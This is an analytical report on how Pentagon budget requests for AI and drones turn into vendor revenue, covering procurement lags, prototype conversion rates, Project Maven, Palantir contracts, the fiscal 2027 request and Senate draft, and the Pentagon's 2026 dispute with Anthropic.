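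The program is small, averaging $550 million a year, or 0.05% of the Pentagon's $1.01 trillion for fiscal 2026. Because of planned price cuts, buying five times as many drones costs only 2.3 times as much. The uncertainty is larger for an individual vendor. Twelve companies share $150 million in the first phase, an average of $12.5 million each, and five share $345 million in the last, an average of $69 million. A vendor's revenue therefore depends on whether it stays in the program as the number of vendors shrinks, much as Microsoft's cloud revenue depended on a single award.

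Large delivery totals can also overstate how many drones the military received. In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that its office for unmanned systems had sent more than 25,000 "autonomous and counter-drone systems" to US forces in the Middle East that year, for about $782 million. But more than 24,000 were counter-drone systems, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Unit Delivers Over 25,000 Drones and Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* (2026). The rest, roughly 6% of the total, were about 1,300 attack drones and just over 100 unmanned boats and submarines.

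### Ukraine: far more drones than anyone forecast

Teal forecast in 2014 that the world would build 35,727 military drones between 2014 and 2023. Ukraine's defense ministry said that it bought more than 1.5 million in 2024, over 40 times as many. That also exceeded the one million that President Volodymyr Zelensky had promised for the year in December 2023.

Most of these were first-person-view drones, small quadcopters that pilots steer into targets using video from an onboard camera. In early 2025 the ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million of them that year for some $2.6 billion, or just under $600 each. Teal's analysts had left out drones that cost less than $10,000, and they classed drones that crash into their targets as missiles. Nearly all of Ukraine's purchases would fall under at least one of these exclusions. The forecast therefore left out the kind of drone that came to dominate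 the war, though it was not wrong by its own rules.

The error in spending was far smaller than the error in the number of drones. Teal had forecast $8.7 billion of world drone production for 2023, including only $373 million for small hand-launched drones. Ukraine's planned drone spending for 2025 was seven times the forecast for small drones, but less than a third of the forecast for all drones. It was well under half of what the Pentagon requested for drones in fiscal 2018, when it planned to buy 807 of them. Forecasters who use American prices to convert drone numbers into spending will get a figure that is far too high.

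Very little of the Ukrainian money paid for AI, because people flew nearly all of these drones by hand. AI's share could grow as more drones carry software that guides them over the last few hundred meters, where jamming often cuts the pilot's signal. If developers earned a hypothetical $60 per drone, about 10% of the price, the 4.5 million drones would bring them $270 million a year. That would be a large business for a startup, but less than 1% of OpenAI's run rate in August 2026.

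### How much of drone spending pays for AI?

Gettinger's 2017 study puts autonomy, swarming and teamwork between drones and crewed vehicles in a separate category, which made up $457 million, or 6.6%, of the fiscal 2018 request for drones. Funding for this category had more than doubled since fiscal 2013, when it was 3.8% of the drone budget. In the 2018 request, the Reaper alone had $1.23 billion, and older aircraft designs made up 59% of the total.

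The share is probably higher now. The $1.7 billion the Pentagon listed for autonomy in fiscal 2021 would be 18% of the $9.39 billion Gettinger counted for drones two years earlier. That is a generous upper estimate, because the autonomy budget also covers systems other than drones and not all research money goes to companies.

These shares allow a rough estimate for fiscal 2026. If drones still take about 3.2% of the $313.4 billion for procurement and research, they cost about $10 billion a year. If autonomy takes 6.6% to 18% of that, it would cost $0.7 billion to $1.8 billion, or 0.07% to 0.18% of the Pentagon's whole budget. Counting every drone maker as an AI vendor would raise the figure to about 1%. The choice of definition changes the forecast by a factor of 6 to 15, while the Pentagon's least accurate drone budget plan was off by less than a factor of two.

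## How does a budget request become a vendor's revenue, and how long does it take?

A company that pitches a new AI product to the Pentagon can expect to wait roughly three and a half to four and a half years for large orders. The Pentagon needs about half of that time to put the purchase into a budget. Most prototypes never lead to large orders. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, signed 450 prototype agreements from 2016 to 2023, and about one in seven led to a production contract in that time. Newer ways of buying have shortened some steps, but there is little evidence that they have shortened the whole process.

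### From a military need to a payment

The armed services start preparing a budget about two years before they can spend the money. Suppose a vendor's prototype passes its tests in December 2026. The services will have drafted their fiscal 2028 plans months earlier, and the President will send that budget to Congress in early 2027, so it will probably be too late to add money for production. The next chance is the fiscal 2029 budget, which the services will draft in 2027 and Congress will receive in early 2028. If Congress passes the appropriation on time, the money will arrive on October 1, 2028, 22 months after the test.

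Congress puts the money into separate accounts. Research money pays for developing and testing a system, and agencies usually have two years to obligate it. Procurement money buys finished equipment and is usually available for three years. Operating money covers day-to-day costs, including many software subscriptions, and is available for one year. An office can't simply use leftover research money to buy 10,000 software licenses.

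These divisions suit weapons better than software, which developers keep changing after the military starts using it. Since fiscal 2021 Congress has let a few software programs pay for everything from one account. The deadlines also affect timing within a year because, as GAO has pointed out, officials want to obligate money before another program takes it. A vendor may therefore receive many of its orders in September, just before the fiscal year ends.

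The table gives typical durations. The prototype figures come from GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) and the weapon figures from GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026).

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Preparing a budget and getting it through Congress | about 2 years |
| Awarding a prototype agreement, Defense Innovation Unit | 172 days on average |
| Building and testing the prototype | 12 to 24 months |
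| Paying an invoice | about 30 days |
| Whole program, rapid route for weapons | 5 years or less (intended) |
| First delivery, largest weapon programs | over 12 years on average |

The first three steps take three and a half to four and a half years in total if the military waits until a prototype works before asking for production money.

The 12-year average is a poor guide to AI revenue. A contractor developing an aircraft usually bills the government for its costs as it works, so it earns money for years before it delivers anything. A software company that sells a finished product earns most of its money after the military places a large order. Under its policy, the Pentagon also expects programs on its special route for software to field a first usable version within a year of obligating money.

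Payment is the quickest step, since the government generally has to pay a valid invoice within 30 days. With subscriptions, payment can come before the vendor records the revenue. If an office pays $12 million in October for a one-year license, the government records the full outlay that month, but the vendor records $1 million of revenue each month for a year.

### What a continuing resolution does to a new program

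Congress often misses the October 1 deadline and then usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps money flowing at about last year's level. While one is in effect, the Pentagon generally can't start new programs or raise production rates. Fiscal 2025 was the first year that the Pentagon spent entirely under continuing resolutions. Two short ones lasted until mid-March 2025, and a third covered the rest of the fiscal year.

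Managers of a new AI program that the Pentagon had planned to start on October 1, 2024, could not sign a contract for five and a half months. The full-year law then let the Pentagon begin some new programs. If this one qualified, its managers had about six months to award a contract with operating money before that money expired, and until September 2026 to obligate research money. If it didn't qualify, it had to wait for the next year's appropriation.

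Short stopgaps instead hold existing programs near the previous year's funding. A program that received $20 million in fiscal 2024 and expected $100 million in fiscal 2025 would have stayed near $20 million under them. AI vendors lose more from this than truck maintenance companies do, because the Pentagon plans much faster growth for AI. The stopgaps also favor companies that already have contracts over newcomers.

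### Why prototypes stall

The Defense Innovation Unit publishes the best figures on how often prototypes lead to purchases. It finds companies with useful commercial technology, signs prototype agreements with them, and pairs them with a military partner, which usually pays most of the cost.

| Fiscal year | New prototype agreements | Moved to production | Success rate to date, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
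| 2021 | 72 | 8 | 41% |
| 2022 | 81 | 17 | 47% |
| 2023 | 90 | 10 | 51% |
| 2024 | 81 | 13 | 56% |

The figures for 2021 come from Edwards (2022), and those for 2022 and 2023 from Defense News (2024) and the Defense Innovation Unit's *FY 2023 Annual Report*. Douglas Beck, then the unit's director, gave the 2024 figures to Congress in his May 2025 testimony, *Science, Technology, and Innovation Posture*.

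By the end of fiscal 2023, 62 of the 450 agreements had led to production, or 14%. Some of the other prototypes were still under way, and leaving out every agreement from the last two years raises the rate to 22%. The reported rates are far higher because they count projects instead of agreements, and only projects with at least one finished prototype.

The unit often pays several companies to work on the same problem, so the 51% is roughly the chance that the military buys something from a project that produces a working prototype. A particular company's chance of getting a production contract is closer to 14% to 22%, which is a better starting point for forecasting a vendor's revenue.

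Even a production contract may not bring in much money. The unit also counts a listing on the government's purchasing schedule as a production contract, though the schedule is a catalog that doesn't guarantee any sales. The 62 contracts had combined ceilings of $5.5 billion, according to GAO. The military would have to order 31% of that to match the $1.7 billion it spent on the prototypes.

The most common explanation for the stalls is the budget. Officials told GAO that even when a prototype works, the office that wants it may struggle to find long-term funding. For example, two companies finished successful prototypes of a small undersea drone in 2019, but the Navy didn't sign a production contract with one of them until 2023. That contract, worth up to $350 million, was the largest to come out of the unit's work at the time.

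Budgeting early helps. The Defense Innovation Unit agreed to develop a set of targeting tools partly because its military partner had already budgeted for production. The vendor finished the prototype in 2023, and the unit had reported a production agreement by November 2024.

Small businesses face a similar gap in the federal Small Business Innovation Research program. It pays for a feasibility study and then a prototype of a new technology, but an agency that wants to buy the product has to find the money elsewhere. An award is therefore weak evidence of future sales.

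The frontier labs' prototype agreements from mid-2025 are now at this stage. OpenAI's was due to last about a year, but the Pentagon has extended it to June 2027, for a total of about two years. That is the upper end of the Defense Innovation Unit's usual range. At that unit's past rates, each lab would have roughly a one-in-five chance of a production contract, but the labs' chances are probably better because the military already uses their models widely. If a production contract for OpenAI needed new money in the budget, large payments would be unlikely before fiscal 2029.

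### Project Maven, from 2017 to 2026

Maven's history shows how long it can take to go from first use to large revenue. The program's budget is classified, according to Lawfare, so the public record probably omits some payments.

| Date | Event | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | The Pentagon founds Project Maven | about $70 million at first |
| December 2017 | First use in military operations | |
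| 2018 | Google withdraws | |
| September 2020 | Palantir contract, to November 2022 | $91.2 million |
| September 2022 | One-year Palantir contract | up to $229 million |
| 2023 | Part of Maven becomes a formal program | |
| May 2024 | Five-year Palantir contract | $480 million ceiling |
| September 2024 | Five-year contract to give all the services access | $99.8 million |
| May 2025 | Increase in the ceiling of the May 2024 contract | to $1.275 billion |
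| August 2025 | Marine Corps license | not published |
| March 2026 | The Pentagon decides to make Maven a department-wide program | |
| April 2026 | Fiscal 2027 request to expand access | over $1.5 billion |

Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, founded Maven to help analysts search drone footage. Congress funded it within two months, and the military was using the software by December, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. The $70 million figure for Maven comes from an encyclopedia article, *Project Maven*, which is less reliable than a budget document. Google left after its employees protested, and Palantir took over as the main contractor, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

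The Pentagon's plans for Maven were unreliable even one year ahead. In its fiscal 2020 budget, the Department of Defense requested $221.2 million for that year and planned about $45 million a year from 2021 through 2024. A year later, Bloomberg Government found $250.1 million for Maven in the fiscal 2021 request, more than five times the planned amount. Some of the difference may come from what each figure includes, but a forecaster who trusted the plan would have expected Maven's funding to fall by about 80%.

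Palantir's early revenue from Maven was modest. The $91.2 million contract that Poulson reported in *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* averaged about $42 million a year. A related contract had paid Palantir another $56.1 million by the time of that report. The one-year contract of 2022 covered AI work for special forces, the Joint Staff and all the services (BNN Bloomberg, 2022), so some of it may not have been for Maven.

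The larger contracts came after 2023. In May 2024, Palantir won a $480 million Army contract for the Maven Smart System, software that shows commanders potential targets and the weapons available to strike them (DefenseScoop, *Palantir lands $480M Army contract for Maven artificial intelligence tech*, 2024). The contract initially covered five of the military's major commands (DefenseScoop, 2025). Palantir then won a $100 million contract to extend access to every service (GovCon Wire, *Palantir Receives $100M Army Contract for Maven Smart System Expansion*, 2024), and the U.S. Marine Corps bought a license for all its personnel.

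By September 2025 the Pentagon had obligated $292.7 million under the May 2024 contract, according to HigherGov's *W911QX24D0012*. That is about $220 million a year, five times the rate of the 2020 contract. Maven took about seven years from its first use to reach that level in public records. Palantir, which took over later, had a shorter wait, and Google received none of the increase.

Maven is also an exception to the pattern of contracts leaving much of their ceilings unused. At that pace, the military will use about 87% of the raised ceiling by May 2029, compared with 17% for the JWCC cloud contract by its end date. A likely reason is that the military already relied on the software when it signed the contract, and Palantir was the only bidder. A ceiling is probably a better guide to revenue when an agency is buying more of something it already uses.

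In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", which has its own place in the long-term budget. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's part of Maven had been one since 2023, according to *Pentagon Expands Use of Palantir AI in New Defense Contract* (2026). Feinberg wrote that the change would provide stable funding (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven*, 2026). CDO Magazine's *Palantir’s Maven AI Set for Long-Term Pentagon Use* (2026) reported that the Pentagon expected to finish the change by September, which would be more than nine years after Maven began.

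The $1.5 billion request for Maven in fiscal 2027, reported in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s nascent BOND program informed Feinberg’s new ‘Funding Palantir’ memo* (2026), is nearly seven times the yearly rate of obligations under the main contract. The request may be realistic because CSIS estimates that the number of users quadrupled to about 80,000 in the year after May 2025. Until Congress passes the fiscal 2027 appropriation, Maven's funding will probably stay close to its previous level.

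### The Army's agreement with Palantir

On July 31, 2025, the Army signed an agreement worth up to $10 billion with Palantir, which replaced 15 contracts with the company and 60 related ones (U.S. Army, 2025). Army offices now order from one catalog with set prices, and each buys only what it has money for (Defense-Aerospace's *U.S. Army Consolidates Software Buying Under $10B Deal With Palantir*, 2025). Other agencies can use the agreement too.

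The agreement speeds up the contracting step. An office that wants Palantir's software no longer has to negotiate its own contract, which can take months. The office still needs an appropriation, so the agreement doesn't shorten the two-year budget cycle. A unit with spare operating money can order at once, but one that wants a large new system has to put it in a budget first.

Three weeks after the signing, HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039* showed $13.8 million in obligations, or 0.14% of the ceiling. Three weeks is too short a time to judge the pace of orders.

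More of these agreements are likely. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer, called the Palantir agreement "one of many", according to Nextgov's *The Army’s giant data deal with Palantir is a harbinger* (2025). They may help established vendors most. Four months before signing with Palantir, the Army canceled plans for another $10 billion software contract, leaving any company that was counting on a share of it to look for other work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Palantir Deal Shifts Army IT Buying Strategy* (2025).

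### Do the newer routes shorten the lag?

Other transaction agreements, like those the frontier labs signed, are meant to speed up the first award. They should also shorten the wait for a production contract, which the Pentagon can award without a second competition if companies competed for the prototype. The Defense Innovation Unit aims to sign an agreement within 60 to 90 days of receiving a proposal, but GAO found that 85% of its awards took longer than 90 days. The unit's average time to award rose from 137 days in fiscal 2021 to 197 in fiscal 2023 (Edwards, 2024).

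Subscriptions can produce revenue faster because an office can buy them with operating money it already has. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot site, had users within months of the labs' first agreements, although ChatGPT and Grok took more than a year to appear on it. Subscription revenue can also disappear quickly, since operating money generally lasts one year and the office must decide each year whether to renew.

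Special funds can provide money until the regular budget catches up. Beck told Congress that $15 million from one such fund helped the Army take small drones from idea to first use in six months, compared with two to five years on the rapid route for weapons. Beck ran the unit, so he had reason to choose a flattering example. In the same testimony, he said the Replicator program would field thousands of drones that summer, but it delivered hundreds.

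Senior officials can also move money between existing programs. In August 2026 Feinberg told the Pentagon to fund up to $243.9 million of Palantir services through March 2027, according to DefenseScoop. Over eight months, that would be up to about $30 million a month, more than the Maven contract's average. He didn't name the products or the source of the money. He also told the military services to look for funding through 2028. This is the quickest route described here, but it depends on one official's support, and a new vendor is unlikely to get the same treatment.

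The Pentagon has also changed its general buying rules. In March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the software route the preferred one for weapons software and ordered wider use of the Defense Innovation Unit's methods. The president issued an order on faster buying in April, and the Pentagon released a broader strategy in November. Congress then added reforms to the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026.

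The early evidence is not encouraging, though we can learn little from it about AI software. GAO's 2026 assessment found that the average wait for a major weapon had grown to more than 12 years, but those programs began long before the reforms. GAO also found that 18 of 40 programs on the rapid route had started with immature technology, which no change in contracting can fix. According to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026), lawmakers were worried by July 2026 that the Pentagon wasn't using the flexibility it already had.

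TITAN, an Army mobile ground station that uses AI to help find targets, moved somewhat faster than the estimate at the start of this section. Palantir won the prototype contract in March 2024, and the Army placed $192 million in production orders two and a half years later, in September 2026 (Smith 2026, *Palantir, Anduril Win $192M in Army TITAN Production Orders*). But the Army had been working on TITAN before the prototype contract and had time to plan the funding, so the reforms may explain little of the speed.

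Slow buying probably delays AI companies' defense revenue more than it reduces the number of companies seeking it. For *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts*, Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms and concluded that they see the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contracting rules.

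A fair test of the reforms would compare the time from prototype to first production order before and after March 2025. That won't be possible until about 2028, because prototypes that began after March 2025 are only now finishing. Until then, forecasters should assume a lag of about four years for vendors that need a new program and a lag of months for vendors that can take orders under an existing contract.

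## How much can politics cut or redirect the money?

Congress can remove most of the AI money in a budget request. For fiscal 2027, the administration asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), the Pentagon's office for drones and other autonomous systems. A Senate committee's November draft would provide about $4 billion, or 7% of the request. The draft had not become law by early December, and DAWG was still limited to roughly its fiscal 2026 funding of $225.9 million.

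The executive branch can also cut off a single company while total spending stays about the same. In early 2026 the Pentagon barred Anthropic's products and made agreements with its rivals. Anthropic's annualized revenue still roughly quadrupled by the end of October.

### What the administration asked for

News reports usually put the fiscal 2027 request at $1.5 trillion, which covers all national defense, including nuclear weapons work outside the Pentagon. The Pentagon's part is $1.45 trillion, with $1.1 trillion in regular appropriations and $350 billion in one-time reconciliation money, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

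The administration had a political reason to split the request between regular appropriations and a reconciliation bill. Regular appropriations need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats can demand more money for civilian programs in return for their support. A reconciliation bill can pass without Democratic votes. In its budget documents, the White House argued that this route would separate Republican priorities from "Democrat waste", according to CSIS.

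Almost all of the new money for AI and drones was in the one-time part. The Department of War grouped it under one heading, which made up 29% of the $350 billion.

| Item | One-time money requested |
|---|---|
| "Drone Dominance" | $53.6 billion |
| "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" | $46.0 billion |
| "AI-Enabled Deterrence" (details classified) | $2.4 billion |
| AI "Pace Setting Projects" | $0.5 billion |
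| Total | $102.5 billion |

The first line matches DAWG's request, since adding it to the $1 billion for DAWG in the regular budget gives exactly $54.6 billion. Despite the shared name, that line is much broader than the $1.1 billion Drone Dominance Program, a series of competitions for small attack drones.

Less than a third of the $53.6 billion would buy unmanned vehicles:

| Purpose | Amount | Share |
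|---|---|---|
| Buying unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles | $16.9 billion | 31% |
| Defenses against drones | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Supplying autonomous forces in a war zone | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Software that lets autonomous systems work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Training, personnel and exercises | $4.3 billion | 8% |

Anduril, for example, could compete for money in three of these rows. Much of the logistics money would go to companies that lease sites, supply containers and move cargo. A forecast that counted the full $54.6 billion as revenue for drone makers would have been far too high even if Congress had approved every dollar.

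### Three prices for the "AI Arsenal"

The Pentagon also wants its own network of AI data centers, which budget documents call both "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" and the "AI Arsenal". Published figures for it include $46 billion, $29.5 billion and $4.2 billion. These probably describe overlapping parts of one request, so adding them would double-count some of the money.

The $46 billion total comes from the Department of War's overview. The law firm Greenberg Traurig describes it as a multi-year investment, so it is not an estimate of spending in 2027. The money would pay for government-owned computing, some centers that contractors own and run, regional centers in the United States and abroad, and portable computing units for forces in the field.

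The $29.5 billion figure comes from DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal*. The budget documents it quotes describe building highly secure data centers at several sites and filling them with a first set of AI chips and supercomputers.

The $4.2 billion figure is the smallest because it covers only one type of account, procurement. The military news site Defence Blog found it in the table of procurement requests, which lists equipment purchases, and MeriTalk also places it in the procurement budget. The Pentagon often pays for one project from several accounts, including research and operating accounts, and that table leaves those two out.

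If the $29.5 billion and the $4.2 billion don't overlap, $12.3 billion of the total is left for everything else. If the $29.5 billion includes the $4.2 billion, $16.5 billion is left. The published descriptions are consistent with either case.

Frontier labs would probably earn little from the AI Arsenal directly, because most of the money would go to companies that make chips and build data centers. The effect on cloud providers is harder to predict. They could run some of the contractor-owned centers, but could lose business if the Pentagon moved work from rented servers to its own.

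The distinction between labs and chip makers matters less for the budget share, since both count as AI vendors. Spread over five years, $46 billion would be $9.2 billion a year, or 0.9% of the Pentagon's $1.01 trillion for fiscal 2026. All AI vendors combined probably receive about that much now. Congress's decision on this item could therefore change a five-year forecast more than any plausible growth in chatbot licenses.

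### How the one-time money disappeared

To pass a reconciliation bill, the House and Senate must first agree on a budget resolution that allows it. Leading Republicans doubted early on that this would happen.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Defense money involved |
|---|---|---|
| April | The administration publishes its request | $350 billion one-time |
| June | Congress passes a reconciliation law for immigration enforcement | none |
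| June | The House Appropriations Committee approves its defense bill | about $1.072 trillion regular |
| July | The House passes a budget resolution for another reconciliation bill | $60 billion one-time |
| August | The Senate postpones a vote on its own resolution | $60 billion one-time |
| November 3 | Democrats win majorities in both chambers | |
| Mid-November | Senate appropriators draft their defense bill | about $1.073 trillion regular |

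In June, Senator Mitch McConnell, who chairs the Senate subcommittee that writes the defense bill, said it was "safe to conclude there will not be a third reconciliation bill", according to ExchangeMonitor's *McConnell* (2026). He called the idea "really not an option" in Breaking Defense's *‘Not an option’: Top Senate defense appropriator says third reconciliation bill unlikely*. Susan Collins, who chairs the full committee, was also opposed. Both are Republicans, and the bill could pass only with Republican votes.

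The House was an obstacle too. An analyst quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Where Things Stand with the Pentagon’s $350 Billion Reconciliation Request* noted that Republicans could lose only one or two votes there and still pass a bill, and one of their swing voters had already said that a third bill was "not happening". Senator Lindsey Graham, the Budget Committee chair, died in July. His sister took his seat within days, but McConnell's long absence left the Republicans' spending plans in doubt, Fortune (2026) reported.

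The $60 billion in the budget resolutions was 17% of the request. Cutting every program by the same percentage would have left about $18 billion for AI and drones. The actual amount would probably have been smaller, because Republicans wanted the bill to cover most of a separate request made in June, largely for the war with Iran. That request included a total of almost $12 billion for drones, satellite tracking, communications, advanced computing and other priorities.

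In late November, Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the defense subcommittee, said that Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation and that the final defense total would probably be closer to $1 trillion (Beinart 2026, *Coons*). As a Democrat, Coons had reason to discourage a Republican bill, but McConnell, a Republican, had reached the same conclusion five months earlier.

The election gives Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027, so Republicans won't be able to pass a reconciliation bill on their own until at least January 2029. Forecasts for fiscal 2028 should assume no one-time reconciliation money. The Pentagon could still receive emergency money for a war, but that normally needs votes from both parties.

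### What survived in the Senate draft

If a reconciliation bill fails, Congress can still fund a program in it through the regular budget. Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the $350 billion one-time request, about a fifth, into regular appropriations, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the draft bill by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans.

They gave priority to missiles and aircraft. The table compares the one-time money requested for four programs with the regular money the draft provides instead.

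| Program | One-time request | Senate draft | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New multi-year missile contracts | $43.4 billion | $40.6 billion | 93% |
| Golden Dome missile defense | $17.1 billion | $9.4 billion | 55% |
| F-35 fighter | $13.0 billion | $5.7 billion | 44% |
| DAWG | $53.6 billion | $3.0 billion | 6% |

The missile figures may not cover exactly the same contracts, but that difference can't explain such a wide gap between missiles and drones. DAWG's request also included defenses against drones, and the draft includes another $2 billion for a separate task force that does this work. Counting that money raises DAWG's share to 9%.

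The $1 billion for DAWG in the regular request is probably on top of the $3 billion. The summary calls the $3 billion "additional" and says it is meant to bring more of DAWG's work into the regular budget. The draft's $6.2 billion total for drones and defenses against them also suggests this. Subtracting the $3 billion for DAWG and the $2 billion for the task force leaves $1.2 billion. That could be for other programs, but it almost exactly matches DAWG's original $1 billion plus the $220 million that the draft adds for Coyotes, small unmanned aircraft that the military uses against drones.

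DAWG would then receive $4 billion, or 7.3% of the $54.6 billion request. Without the $1 billion, the figure is 5.5%.

These percentages somewhat overstate the cut, since the administration planned to spend the one-time money over several years and the Senate draft covers only one. Spread over five years, the request comes to about $11.7 billion a year, so $4 billion would be about a third of that. This assumes Congress provides a similar amount every year, which the committee seems to intend but cannot guarantee.

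Four billion dollars is also almost 18 times what DAWG received in fiscal 2026. A forecaster who applied 20% growth to the 2026 budget would have expected $271 million, about a fifteenth of the draft amount. A forecaster who trusted the request would have expected almost 14 times the draft amount. The geometric mean of the 2026 budget and the request, which is their midpoint in ratio terms, is $3.5 billion, close to the draft amount. One case isn't enough to establish this as a good rule, but it is a better starting point than either extreme when a program's request is hundreds of times its last budget.

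The AI Arsenal probably received no larger a share of its requested money than the drones did. The missiles, Golden Dome, the F-35, DAWG and the drone-defense task force account for about $61 billion of the nearly $69 billion that the committee moved, if all of that $61 billion came from the one-time request. The remaining $8 billion or so also had to cover other missiles. Even if all of it had gone to AI computing, the AI Arsenal would have received less than a fifth of the $46 billion requested for it.

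Several things could explain why missiles did so much better. US forces had used up large stocks of them, and the committee wrote that operations in 2026 had exposed how low stocks were. The missile programs had existing production lines and known prices. By contrast, DAWG was a small office requesting more than 200 times its previous budget, and some of its plans are classified. The AI Arsenal had never received any money. CSIS notes that the one-time request gave Congress little public detail about spending from the accounts that Pentagon leaders control directly, which include all the AI and drone money.

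Vendors would receive only part of the $4 billion. If DAWG divided it in the same proportions as the request, leaving out defenses against drones, about $1.7 billion would buy unmanned vehicles and $0.5 billion would pay for autonomy software. Together, that is 0.2% of the Pentagon's fiscal 2026 budget, which would be a noticeable addition to AI vendors' current share of probably between 0.5% and 1%.

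### Where things stood in early December

The amount in the Senate draft is not final. It comes from a committee text dated November 15, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026) describes as a draft for the committee and its staff to use in preparing to amend the bill.

Its total is also probably too high. The committee recommended $1,072.7 billion, within $25 million of the administration's request for this bill. It funded the programs it rescued by cutting other parts of the regular request. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, gave the $1.15 trillion regular request "zero" chance of passing, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Coons's figure of about $1 trillion would be 13% below that request. A 13% cut to every program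 would reduce DAWG's $4 billion to about $3.5 billion. Negotiators may cut it by more, because it is easier to drop a proposed increase than to shrink a program that already has staff and contracts.

The stopgap law that funds the government expires on December 11, and most members of Congress expect another one. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Appropriations Committee, told reporters the next one would probably last until February or March, according to Trapnell. On December 3, Senate Majority Leader John Thune took a first procedural step toward a package that would combine a stopgap with the annual defense policy bill. Senate Republicans were becoming more open to a Democratic proposal that could block money for offensive operations against Iran while providing new money for missiles and other needs.

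A stopgap is worse for AI and drones than for most of the defense budget. It extends only the previous year's regular appropriations, so one-time reconciliation money doesn't continue. If the next stopgap runs until March 31, as the White House has suggested, DAWG would have about $113 million for the first half of the fiscal year, assuming it gets half of its 2026 amount. The AI Arsenal would have nothing, because it had no regular budget in 2026 and the Pentagon generally can't start new programs under a stopgap.

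Congress can write exceptions into the law. The White House has requested them for Golden Dome and a new battleship, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). An exception for DAWG would be an early sign that the program has enough support to keep its increase.

A reasonable forecast for DAWG's fiscal 2027 appropriation is between $1 billion, the amount in the regular request, and $4 billion, the amount in the Senate draft. The appropriation could fall to about $226 million if Congress funds the Pentagon through stopgap bills for the whole year, as it did in fiscal 2025, and makes no exception for drones.

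### How quickly does one-time money reach vendors?

Almost a year after Congress approved such money in the July 2025 reconciliation law, the Pentagon had obligated "a mere 50 percent" of it, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*. If that share applies to the full $152.3 billion, the Pentagon had committed about $76 billion and had about the same amount left.

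The committee presents this as evidence that one-time money moves more slowly than regular appropriations. It has an interest in that conclusion because reconciliation takes power away from it. The armed services committees write the defense part of a reconciliation bill, while the appropriations committees write the regular defense spending bill, according to the Congressional Research Service. Agencies also have until the end of fiscal 2029 to obligate the 2025 money, so they have little reason to hurry.

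Still, a 50% rate matters for a forecast. If Congress had approved the $46 billion for the AI Arsenal and the Pentagon had committed it at the same pace, about $23 billion would have been under contract after a year. The vendors' revenue would have come even later, as they delivered chips and finished buildings.

The 50% also covers the entire law, from ships to barracks, so the drone and AI projects could have moved much faster or slower. Congress had trouble tracking the money. According to ArcaMax, Coons told the administration in February 2026 that before asking for more it "might explain to me how you’re spending the first $150 billion".

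The unspent half matters more now than it did when the administration expected another $350 billion. A stopgap doesn't renew reconciliation money, but it leaves in place what Congress has already provided. A drone maker whose program has money left from the 2025 law could receive orders in early 2027, while a competitor relying on the new request has to wait.

### How the Pentagon dropped Anthropic

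Congress sets the amount for a program, but the executive branch chooses the supplier, and it can change that choice in a few days. It did so with Anthropic in early 2026, even though US forces were using Claude through Palantir's targeting software.

The dispute was about Anthropic's terms of use, which ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Officials argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful military operations its product may support. Anthropic replied that AI models were not reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that the law did not yet account for how much AI could reveal by combining data about ordinary people.

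The talks broke down in late February 2026. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would label the company a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon made the label official in early March. The label is meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage or spy on military systems. It can also affect sales to private companies, since defense contractors may have to stop using the supplier's products in their military work.

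Within hours of the president's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide its models on classified networks. The Pentagon's similar agreements with xAI, Google and others gave it several possible replacements for Claude.

Anthropic sued, and in late March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. But in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation that the Pentagon had made under a different law. The litigation was still going on in late October.

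### Did the ban hurt Anthropic's revenue?

In their March court filings, Anthropic's executives warned that the ban threatened the $500 million they had expected from the public sector in 2026, as well as sales to defense contractors.

No such loss is visible in Anthropic's total revenue. Its run rate rose from about $19 billion in March to an estimated $80 billion at the end of October, or about $250 million a day on average, so losing the entire $500 million would have offset about two days of growth.

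This comparison can't show how much the ban cost, for several reasons:

- **Other growth hides the loss.** Demand for Claude rose so quickly in 2026 that Anthropic could have lost every government customer without a visible dip in its total revenue.
- **The ban may not have applied fully.** The courts blocked some of the measures, at least for a time, and agencies and contractors may have continued to use Claude.

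- **Indirect effects could go either way.** Some contractors may have avoided Claude, while other customers may have chosen it because they agreed with Anthropic's position.

A better test would compare defense contractors that used Claude before March with similar companies that do no military work. If the contractors' spending on Claude grew much more slowly afterward, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the ban's effect on them. Only Anthropic has the data for this. Its public-sector revenue for 2026 would also help, because forecasters could compare it with the $500 million forecast, although that forecast included contracts the Pentagon had not yet signed.

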